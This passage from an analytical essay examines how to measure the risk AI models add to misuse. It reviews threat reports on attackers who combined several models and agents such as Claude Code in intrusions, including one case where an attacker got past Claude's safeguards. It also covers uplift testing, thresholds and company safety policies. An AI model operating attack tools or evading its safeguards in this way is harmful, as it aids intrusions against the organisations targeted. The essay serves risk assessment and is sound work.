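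Nearly all of the many articles about the breach repeat Gambit's findings, so their agreement adds little evidence. Dragos did its own analysis, which counts for more, but at Gambit's invitation and using material that Gambit had recovered.

### Actors who move between models

OpenAI had noticed attackers using several models before Gambit published anything. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its threat report for October of that year, says that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that more and more of them seemed to be using multiple models. It gives three examples:

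- A Russian influence operation, "Stop News", had ChatGPT write scripts for short news videos, and then write prompts that appeared to be meant for another company's video generator.
- A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for fraudulent emails and malware, and asked it about automating more of the work with the Chinese model DeepSeek.
- An influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to the same actor as one that OpenAI had shut down the year before.

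Only the first is a fairly clear case of tools working together, though OpenAI could not confirm which video model the operators used. The second may never have gone beyond research. In the third, the actor may have moved to a new supplier after losing the old one, which would make the two companies' models substitutes.

"Stop News" gained little from its more elaborate production process. AI made its videos cheaper to produce, but the operation still lacked an audience. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. Its 50 YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views each, and OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared them.

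OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Russian-linked user who generated seven posts with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The model and prompt were the same for all six, so the difference in reach almost certainly came from the accounts. Six posts are a tiny sample, and their wording differed, but a large following would clearly have helped the smallest account more than a better language model would.

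The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the politician who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also claimed that colleagues ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines.

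The evidence doesn't show that one model replaced another. The user's request already contained a six-part plan, and the progress report followed five of the parts. The user also described a workforce of hundreds, any of whom could have finished the plan without AI. The refusal may not have hindered the campaign much, because ChatGPT had little to add. The campaign didn't achieve much either, and the videos that OpenAI traced had at most four views each.

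### What "no novel capability" means

In the October report, OpenAI found that its models had given attackers no new offensive capabilities. The Chinese-language group, for instance, mainly gained fluent writing in several languages and faster fixes when code failed. Dragos likewise found that the Mexican attacker's tools relied on publicly documented techniques. It found that AI mainly helped the attacker work faster, producing within hours tools that would normally take days or weeks to develop.

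These findings are compatible with substantial uplift, because someone can succeed more often by using old methods that were once too slow or difficult for them. SOCRadar notes that the attacker in Mexico asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems. Speed alone can also increase harm. In SaferAI's formula, doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected harm, even if each attempt is no more likely to work.

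The finding also depends on the baseline. OpenAI concluded that its models offered one group of malware developers nothing they could not have found in publicly available resources. This is a judgement about marginal risk, because it compares ChatGPT with everything else available. It does not show how much the group gained from AI as a whole. It also concerns the models of 2025, and in AISI's tests newer models have since completed long simulated attacks that no earlier model could finish.

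### How much one company can see

An AI company can search the records of its own service, but it usually can't see what a user does with the answers or which other models the user consults. Models that people run on their own computers leave no records with any company. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations of this kind at OpenAI, said that investigators get "just a glimpse" of an operation that uses several models, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*. OpenAI had already described itself as "only one part of the world of AI" in its June 2025 threat report.

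Each company sees only part of an operation, which can distort its conclusions about how attackers use each tool. Axios reports that the actors OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out their plans with other models. "Stop News" fits that pattern, but OpenAI saw the planning directly and only inferred the rest. A company whose model did the later work might have seen many requests for video clips and no sign of a plan.

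A company that sees only its own records can miss how its model complemented another. Much of the activity in the October report was what OpenAI calls a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or modifying code, that are harmless in most contexts. If two models each handle ordinary-looking parts of a project, each company could conclude from its own records that its model contributed little, even if the project depended on both. Sharing records can correct this. OpenAI connected the two influence operations only because Anthropic had published a detailed report on one of them.

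The Mexican case is unusually informative because Gambit found the attacker's own files, including long conversations with Claude, exposed on the internet. Investigators therefore did not have to rely on either company's records. An investigator can use files like these to see what both models did and the order in which the attacker used them.

### Agents joined to other software

In other cases, attackers combined an AI agent with conventional software or with a second agent. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic later reviewed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. According to Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code*, the review revealed that the espionage group had connected existing security-testing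 tools to Claude Code so that the agent could operate them.

This resembles the toolkit experiment on simulated networks, in which models achieved almost nothing until they had software to carry out their plans. The campaign doesn't show whether the same was true of real targets, because nobody knows how many of the 30 the group would have breached with Claude alone or with skilled people running the same tools.

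Google's reports cover Gemini. FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission* reports that in the last quarter of 2025, Google's analysts documented state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using the model at every stage of an attack. This finding describes the groups collectively and doesn't show that any one group used Gemini throughout an attack. A group might have used it for one stage and a competitor's model for the next.

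Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes an operation named Bissa, which had been stealing login credentials since September 2025 and had more than 900 confirmed compromises. Its operator broke in with scanning software and used two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, to understand and repair that software and to decide which victims were most valuable. OpenClaw was also running a Claude model, so the second agent offered a different way of working more than an independent opinion. The stolen credentials included some for the services of at least eight AI providers. An attacker who used these would appear in a provider's records as the legitimate customer, which would make it even harder to tell which models the attacker had combined.

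By September 2026, Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, had described two more campaigns in Latin America. The first affected a Mexican transport organisation, government ministries, and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The second targeted Brazil's financial sector. In the first campaign, the attackers' server hosted NextChat, which lets a user put the same question to several models and compare the answers. Unit 42 cites other researchers' reports of attackers using Claude and GPT-4.1.

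Unit 42's evidence that AI wrote the attackers' scripts is partly circumstantial. Unit 42 cites long series of numbered files, each apparently fixing a fault in the one before, and file names that seem more typical of a language model than of a programmer. In the Brazilian campaign, the attackers tried nine versions of one tool within two hours. A person could produce similar files, though probably not so quickly. If AI did produce those versions, it mainly helped by reducing the time and effort each retry took.

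The attackers in the first campaign had access to several models but left their own server open to anyone, which is how Unit 42 could study it. They could have got advice to secure it from any good chat model, but presumably they hadn't noticed the problem and never asked, much as the footbridge builder uses a new tool on only half of the decisions it could correct.

Gambit reported a ransomware case in August 2026. According to Hyrax's *Ransomware Affiliate Used Claude Code to Plan Intrusions Across Six Orgs* (2026), a suspected member of a ransomware group used Claude Code during intrusions into at least six organisations.

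### Why cases cannot show how the gains combined

Measuring how two tools interact requires attackers' success rates with both tools, with each tool alone, and with neither. A case report doesn't supply any of these four rates. The Mexican breach is a single outcome for an attacker who had both models, and nobody knows how similar attackers would have done with only one model or with neither. The attacker compromised nine organisations, but calculating a success rate would also require the number they tried and failed to enter. Anthropic's 2025 report gives an approximate number of attempts for the campaign it describes, but there is no comparison group.

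We can't tell from the number of cases whether using several AI tools helped the attackers. Suppose 60% of all attackers use several tools, and the extra tools make no difference to their success. About 60% of successful attacks will still involve several tools, and a reader who sees only the successes may think the combination caused them. As using several tools becomes normal, reports of it will become more common whether or not it helps.

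The known cases are also unrepresentative. Gambit, Unit 42 and the investigators of Bissa all learned much of what they know from material that attackers had left exposed. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* says the server that revealed Bissa had been active for months. More careful attackers would be missing from this record, and so would people who tried several models, got nowhere and gave up. Missing the careful attackers could make combined tools look less dangerous than they are, while missing the failed attempts could make them look more dangerous, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

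Most of these reports come from companies with something to sell. Gambit released its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, as Claims Journal noted. Dragos, SOCRadar, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against the kinds of attack they describe. AI companies, by contrast, have an interest in showing that they catch misuse and that their models add little to it. A finding is more persuasive when it runs against its publisher's interest. Two examples are Anthropic's admission that the attacker got past Claude's safeguards and Dragos' statement that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, although Dragos still recommends more monitoring of industrial networks.

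Account bans might offer a rough substitute for a comparison group. When a company closes an attacker's accounts partway through an operation, the attacker loses one tool and keeps the rest. If the work continues at the same pace, the lost model was probably replaceable. If the work stalls at the steps that model used to handle, it was supplying something the others lacked. The attacker might also slow down out of fear of discovery, so a single ban would prove little, but a pattern across many bans could be informative. Investigators would need either the attacker's own files or records from several companies, covering the weeks before and after each ban.

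## What tests of a single model can and cannot show

Account bans and attackers' files provide evidence only after a model is released, so a developer deciding whether to release one has to rely on tests. These usually compare people who have the new model and a search engine with people who have only the search engine. They measure how much the model adds to a search engine, which may differ greatly from how much it adds to the other AI tools people already use.

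The two extreme cases used earlier to explain Shapley values make the difference clear: interchangeable models, either of which raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%, and models that are useless alone but achieve the same rise together. Suppose one of the models is new and a rival company already sells the other. Three tests would give these gains in percentage points:

| Comparison | Interchangeable models | Models that work only together |
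|---|---|---|
| New model and search, against search alone | 30 | 0 |
| New model, rival's model and search, against rival's model and search | 0 | 30 |
| Both models and search, against search alone | 30 | 30 |

The usual test, shown in the top row, overstates the new model's own contribution when the models are interchangeable, because keeping that model off the market would prevent nothing. When the models work only together, the test shows no uplift, even though releasing the new model would quadruple the success rate. The pair of models that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested came close to this second case, succeeding far more often together than either did alone.

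The middle row measures marginal risk, and correctly predicts what would change if the developer held the new model back today. The bottom row measures combined uplift, which best indicates how much danger the two models pose to the public. No row can replace the other two, but a developer that ran the first two tests could at least tell whether its model was a substitute or a complement.

### The case for measuring marginal risk

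*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for judging a model by what it adds. The paper is about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, but its argument also applies to models that a company keeps on its own servers.

They start from the observation that a dangerous answer from a model proves little by itself. A language model may correctly describe a pathogen, but so may Wikipedia. It may write a convincing fraudulent email, but spam filters work on emails from people and machines alike. Their framework therefore asks an analyst to take six steps:

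1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this risk already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what the models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make the studies wrong. The gaps also helped explain why researchers kept disagreeing, since they had often analysed different steps.

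The framework can produce a high estimate as well as a low one. People had long used photo-editing software to make fake sexual images of others without consent. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open image models added considerable risk, because a non-expert could use a version adapted to depict a particular person, and good defences were hard to find. They judged the added risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too.

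Kapoor and colleagues' cybersecurity estimate dates from February 2024 and does not describe current models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved, so each use of their framework needs new evidence.

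The argument is strongest where restricting a model would sacrifice real benefits. Open models let outside researchers examine how a model works, and let hospitals and banks keep sensitive data on their own machines. If a danger would be just as great without a model, banning it loses these benefits without protecting anyone. An analyst who looks for what the model adds may also find that the bottleneck is elsewhere. In biology, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main barrier, and that measures later in the process could do more good.

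Tests of marginal risk can also account for complementary tools better than critics sometimes acknowledge. A proper test gives both groups all the other tools on the market, so it includes any benefit of combining the new model with them. But developers often claim a low marginal risk after testing the model only against a search engine, or after checking that a rival's model gets similar scores. Two models with the same score may have different strengths, so someone could gain a good deal from having both.

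Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing added risk against added benefit, and it covers only known kinds of misuse. It can help identify when several companies need to act together, but it includes no way to make them do so.

### How small steps add up

Every model that a developer releases becomes part of the baseline for measuring the next one's marginal risk. Suppose people succeed at a task 20% of the time, and ten new models each raise the success rate by a tenth of its previous value. After the tenth release, the rate is about 52%, or 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰).

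*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. If evaluators compared each release in the example only with its predecessor, none would reach this threshold, because the largest single rise is 4.7 points, although the total is 32. None would reach a relative threshold of 25% either, since each release raises the chance of success by only 10%. The total could reach 32 points without anyone using all ten models at once, because each model could simply replace the one before it.

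Raman and colleagues, writing for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, call it a "slippery slope" to use existing models as a baseline. They accept that comparing a new language model with others on the market can be informative, but don't want that to be the only comparison. They object most strongly when a developer justifies an open-weight release by saying that its previous open release was nearly as dangerous, because the developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

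Lowering the threshold would catch smaller increases, but Raman and colleagues point out that if any detectable increase counted as intolerable, developers would have an incentive to run insensitive tests. The researchers suggest that small increases should instead prompt a closer look and more work on safeguards. In the ten-release example, that would help only if someone tracked the total increase across releases.

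Another solution is to fix the date of the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses the models of 2023 for one of its biological thresholds. If evaluators compared all ten models with the original 20%, the ninth would cross the 25-point threshold with a total rise of 27 points, even though it improved on the eighth by only about 4 points.

A fixed date creates two practical problems. The first is that a control group gets harder to find each year, as AI becomes part of ordinary software and people forget how they worked without it. The second is deciding which tools to give the treatment group. If it gets only the new model and the tools of 2021, the test will miss the effect of any complement released since then. If it gets all of today's tools, the test measures combined uplift and can't show how much of the gain came from the new model.

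A fixed baseline also means that a developer could cross the threshold with a model that merely copies one already on sale, which may seem unfair. But a baseline that included existing models would be worse when many of them are interchangeable, because each developer could point to the others' models and none would have to take precautions.

An absolute limit on risk needs no baseline. A regulator or company would set the highest acceptable level of risk and refuse any release that exceeded it, whatever competitors had done. According to Raman and colleagues, a December 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI took a broadly similar approach. It asked developers to describe the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model because they could not keep the risk below an unacceptable level.

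Anthropic has withdrawn a promise of this kind. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

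The explanation is a reasonable argument against one company binding itself alone, but a weaker one against absolute limits that apply to everyone. Anthropic thinks third-party oversight of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. It also has a commercial interest in being free to continue, which is a reason for someone else to judge when its argument applies.

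### What company policies require

Company policies are more specific about the tools a model should have in tests than about other companies' models. OpenAI requires its testers to use the model's most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities because better scaffolds may appear later, and says it will reassess its tests when they do.

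A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" grade for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting serious flaws when it has tools. Astra was the first model to receive this grade, and OpenAI describes what it can do "with the right tools and access". So although OpenAI assigns the grade to a model, the grade reflects what the model and its tools can do together. Someone with the same model and poorer tools might be much less dangerous.

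Google also tries to test its models with additional software and computing power. Anthropic's policy leaves the choice of tests open, on the grounds that the field is changing too fast to specify them in advance. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's explicitly requires a trial in which people use a competitor's model alongside the company's own.

Raman and colleagues recommend testing how models interact, and warn that testing them individually may produce "disproportionately low measures" of the risk. They note that American and British government bodies have advised developers to investigate what happens when people combine general models with narrower scientific tools. Their 25-point threshold applies to one model at a time, although they say evaluators should take interactions into account.

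OpenAI and Anthropic pay more attention to competitors when they decide which safeguards to use. OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk already created by other companies' models, so the company uses a fixed baseline to grade a model's abilities and a moving one to judge its safeguards. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards on three conditions:

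- It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but would only partly do so. If every careful company adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards until they were slightly better than those of the least careful company. The first condition therefore matters most, and it is hard to check without testing models together. A company that assumed its model was interchangeable with a careless rival's would conclude that relaxing its safeguards was harmless, which could be badly wrong if the models were complements.

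If Anthropic believes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little, its own rules require it to publish a comparison with competitors' abilities and safeguards. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what other companies' models already make possible.

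Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. It promises that if it has a clear lead in developing models that could automate AI research, it will delay further work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions. The policy contains no equivalent promise for when some competitors are careless, although Anthropic says it might still pause.

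Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report covering all the models it has released to the public. This moves away from judging models one at a time, since the company has to consider its older models alongside the newest. But Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to test the models in combination, and each report covers only Anthropic's models.

These documents may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra approached the "Critical" threshold. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document that explained how its practices meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code, and described the existing framework as the foundation for both.

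### One assistant compared with none

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example that Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 includes a formal model of uplift. It estimates the expected harm in a year with the company's AI assistant and without it, and subtracts one from the other. In each case, the expected harm is:

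attempts per year × damage per success × average chance that an attempt succeeds

The average chance comes from two curves. One shows how likely a person is to have succeeded after working for a given time. The other shows how long different people are willing to keep going. In the notation of the paper, if p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how many people stop at each time, the average is ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. With a attempts a year and damage D per success, the uplift is:

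U = aD ∫ [p_with(t) − p_without(t)] f(t) dt

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each successful attempt causes $50 million of damage, and half of the people making them give up after one month and the rest after six months.

| | Chance after one month | Chance after six months | Average | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 4% | 2% | $20 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6% | $60 million |
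| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 8% | 4% | $40 million |

The assistant's uplift is $40 million a year without safeguards and $20 million with them. The model represents safeguards as lost time. In the last row, each person loses a month, so six months of work with safeguards gets them only as far as five months without them.

The calculation gives a company a number to compare with a limit it set in advance. The company also has to state its assumptions, which makes it easier for critics to find the doubtful ones. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a careful analyst can choose figures that are more likely to overestimate risk than underestimate it. They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but consider it better than no model.

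The formula measures the effect of only one new assistant and counts everything else on the market in the "no assistant" row. If a rival already sold an interchangeable assistant without safeguards, the damage in that row would be $60 million, and the company's uplift would be zero even if it removed all its own safeguards.

An analyst could extend the formula to two assistants, A and B, by drawing four curves instead of two. The uplift from A for people who already have B would be:

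U(A given B) = aD ∫ [p_AB(t) − p_B(t)] f(t) dt

The interaction, in dollars per year, would be this figure minus A's uplift for people without B. The mathematics is no harder, but experts would have to estimate two more curves, and they already have little evidence for the original two.

Measuring time can also reveal complementary tools that would be missed by measuring only success. Suppose a project takes ten weeks unaided, and a person will spend only six weeks on it. Two tools each save two weeks on different parts of the work. With either tool alone, the project would still take eight weeks, so the person gives up, but with both it takes six weeks and succeeds. A trial of each tool alone would show no effect on success, but would show the two weeks saved if it also recorded progress.

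Other assumptions become less plausible when people use several assistants. The example holds the number of attempts constant, but more people might try if they had better tools. It also assumes that safeguards slow people down without changing their requests or the order in which they make them, but people with several assistants may divide their work differently. Finally, it relies on experts to confirm that the assistant can increase the risk in only one way. An expert who considered the assistant alone could easily overlook a danger that depended on another company's tool.

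One practice in the example would help with combinations of tools. The company keeps testing its safeguards after release and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues intend this mainly for safeguards that stop working, but a company could also update the same calculation whenever a competitor releases an important new tool.

### Better comparisons

The simplest improvement is to give one group every tool a real person would be likely to use, and compare it with a group that has a fixed, older set. Both large biology trials did something close to this by offering models from several companies. This design is the best one for estimating combined uplift, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess which tools will work well together. However, participants need time to learn the tools, or the trial will understate what a practised user could do.

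An evaluator can measure what one model contributes by removing it and leaving everything else in place. Doing this for each of five tools requires seven groups: one with all five, one with none, and five that each lack a different tool. If success falls sharply when the new model is missing, the other tools cannot replace it. This comparison is the most relevant one for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because it shows what people can do with and without the model when they have the other tools either way.

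Removing tools one at a time does not show whether they matter when several are interchangeable. If users have three similar chat models, removing any one of them will not change how often they succeed, even if they need at least one. The evaluator should therefore also remove whole classes of tool, such as all the chat models or all the specialised software. If success falls only when the whole class is missing, its members are substitutes, and no single developer could reduce the risk much by withdrawing its own model.

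Results also go out of date when someone releases a new tool. A developer that finds no complement to its model in March may find one in June, even if the model hasn't changed. Repeating a full trial after every release would be impossible, but an evaluator could keep a standard task and a trained pool of volunteers, and add a group when an important new tool comes out. Each round would need its own control group, because volunteers recruited in different months may differ in skill and in how much AI they already use.

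A factorial trial, which tests every combination of tools, provides the most information. It needs four groups for two tools and 32 for five. Researchers can run a carefully chosen 16 of the 32 and still estimate how each pair of tools interacts, if they assume that interactions among three or more tools are negligible. That assumption is risky here, because a project with several necessary steps may need three tools at once.

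### What a factorial trial costs

Interactions need much larger trials than the average effects of single tools. Let N people be divided equally among the four groups of a two-by-two trial, and let σ² be the variance of their scores. The average effect of tool A, which statisticians call its main effect, is the difference between the half of the people who had A and the half who did not. Its variance is:

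σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2) = 4σ²/N

The interaction is A's effect among people who have B, minus its effect among people who do not. That calculation uses all four groups separately, so their variances add up:

4 × σ² ÷ (N/4) = 16σ²/N

The estimate of an interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. The required number is also inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many people.

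The table gives approximate totals for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the usual 5% significance level, when about half the participants succeed.

| What the trial must detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| Main effect of 10 percentage points | 785 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 3,140 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 12,560 |
| Interaction of 30 points | 350 |

A trial like the eight-week laboratory one, but with 3,140 people, would cost about $39 million at the same cost per person. No developer is likely to pay that for each new model, and the trial would take so long to organise that people would have stopped using the tested models by the time the results came out.

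The last row of the table is more encouraging, because strong complements, which are the most dangerous, take far fewer participants to detect than weak ones. Suppose tool B does nothing alone but adds 30 points for people who have A. The interaction is 30 points, while B's main effect is only 15, the average of 0 and 30. A factorial trial then needs no more people to detect the interaction than to detect B's main effect.

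A trial of moderate size can also rule out the largest interactions. With 400 people, the 95% interval for the interaction would extend about 20 points on either side of the estimate. If the estimate were near zero, the evaluator could rule out an interaction of 25 points but not one of 10. Raman and colleagues propose a similar rule for single models, in which a developer would run a larger trial unless the upper end of the interval was below the threshold. This would prevent developers from using a small, imprecise trial as evidence of safety.

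Recording progress at several points, as Los Alamos proposed, would make the trials cheaper. So would testing the same people with different sets of tools, as the digital biology trial did with ten of its participants, because this removes much of the variation caused by differences in skill. Reusing participants works well for separate questions, but less well for laboratory work, where people remember what they learned with the previous set of tools.

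Evaluators can also test combinations of tools first with AI agents in place of human users. They can run an agent thousands of times with every combination, which makes even small interactions between tools detectable. Only the combinations that look promising would then need a human trial. But agents don't get confused by conflicting advice in the same way people do, and they don't do the physical work. Screening with agents would therefore be most reliable for digital steps, and it could miss a combination that helps mainly because one tool teaches the user something.

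### Who should answer for a combination

There are good reasons to keep making decisions one model at a time. A developer can delay its own model, add safeguards to it or withdraw it, but it cannot do the same to a competitor's. It also has to decide by a deadline, and the possible combinations of tools are practically unlimited. If a regulator held each developer responsible for everything its model might do alongside any other tool, a careless company could make another developer's harmless product unlawful by releasing something that happened to complement it.

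Testing one model often gives a fair approximation of the uplift from several tools combined, because the best chat model usually provides most of the benefit of having several, and developers already test their models with many of the tools that users would add.

These arguments support making each developer responsible for its own model, but a developer can take that responsibility without testing the model in isolation. A car maker is responsible only for its own cars, yet it tests them on roads that other people built. A developer could likewise be responsible for what its model adds, and measure this with the search engines, rival models and specialised programs that people are likely to have. It would need to compare results with both a fixed older baseline and today's tools. The first comparison would show when a series of releases that each add little has added up to a large increase,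 and the second would show which current tools make the model much more useful when combined with it.

No developer is well placed to measure the total risk from everyone's models. It may not have access to its competitors' models without their safety filters, and it has an interest in how credit and blame are divided. An independent organisation could do this better. The nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, for example, used unfiltered models from three competing companies. Raman and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% wanted third parties to set the limits as well.

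Neither developers nor independent testers can fully solve the problem of timing. If a new tool is dangerous when combined with an older model, the older model's developer can respond only if it still controls access. Developers give up that control when they release open weights, so they have to allow for tools that do not yet exist when deciding whether to release. Raman and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of safety, for example by setting the threshold for such models halfway between what a novice and an expert can do. The right margin depends on how much a future tool might add, which no test can measure at the time of release.
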